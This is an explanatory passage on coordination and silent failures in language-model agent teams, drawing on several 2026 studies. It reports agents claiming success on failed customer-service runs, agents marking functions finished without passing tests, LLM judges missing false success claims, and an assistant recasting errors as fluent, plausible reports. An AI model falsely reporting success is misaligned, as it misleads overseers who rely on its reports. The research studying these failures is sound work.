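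A small experiment shows that a workflow can be valid but still give the wrong answer. Language models wrote workflows to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators. In some runs, the problem included a division by zero, and the instructions required an answer of 0 for the whole problem. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on its first attempt in all ten runs, and all ten ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10, and nothing signaled a problem as they ran. Three weaker models never wrote a valid workflow, but their failures were easy to see because ZipperGen rejected their attempts before running anything.

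### Stale information in coding teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents interfere with one another when they share files. Teams of one to five agents had to write 20 short Python functions, each in its own file. All agents in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). A program assigned the functions in advance for some teams, while agents in the other teams chose their own work and discussed it as they went.

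The tasks also differed in how many functions depended on earlier ones. If a fraction p of the work can happen in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from s agents to

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one agent when p is 0.9, but only about 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2. Real teams fall below these limits because they also spend time coordinating.

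| Median result | Work assigned in advance | Agents choose their work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Agents that chose their own work sometimes edited the same file at once, replaced a teammate's earlier work, or started a function before the ones it depended on were ready. Their one advantage was that faster agents could take over work from slower ones.

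All the agents saw a shared list of who was doing what, but it did not prevent these conflicts because the agents responded at the same time in each round and could not see what the others were claiming. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

A file lock stopped two agents from writing to a file at the same moment and notified the agent it blocked, so those collisions could be detected. But this kind of lock does not stop an agent from overwriting a teammate's work in a later round, after the teammate has finished with the file.

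Larger teams sent more messages. When agents chose their own work, larger teams also used more tokens but were no faster. Teams that chose their own work needed 91 repeat runs because they ran out of time, while teams with assigned work needed none. Mieczkowski and colleagues left out runs that still failed after two repeats, so the table probably overstates the speed of teams that chose their own work.

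The comparison does not show that a central coordinator is better at resolving conflicts. The program that assigned the work knew all the dependencies and gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent, so the teams with assigned work had far less to coordinate. The agents also reported their own functions as finished, and the system accepted these reports without checking that the functions passed their tests.

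### How often failures go unnoticed

An agent's claim that it completed a task is weak evidence that it did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by single agents in simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline runs and 47 percent of failed retail runs, compared with 3 percent of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may explain the difference, but the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

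Language models used as judges did not reliably detect false claims of success. Advani measured how often a judge gave a false claim a higher suspicion score than a genuine one, where guessing would give 50 percent. None of the five judge models exceeded 65 percent with any prompt, partly because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83 percent on tasks it had not seen.

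Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MAESTRO* that about 75 percent of the failures in their tests of multi-agent systems were silent. Most of these were answers that looked plausible but lacked necessary detail, and the rest contained wrong facts. Nearly all the other failures were crashes, timeouts and empty answers.

Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven code-repair systems, or 17 percent of runs. Four of the systems used several agents, some with a reviewer, but the reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, so a reviewer may have missed the same errors as the agent whose work it checked. The rate could differ with newer models or a team that mixes models.

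The figures from deployed systems are more limited. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks, most of which kept passing during silent failures. People noticed roughly 70 percent of these failures by looking at the output. That percentage covers only failures that someone eventually discovered, and the number of undiscovered failures is unknown. In the most dangerous cases, the language model turned an error message into a fluent, plausible report, making the failure harder to spot.
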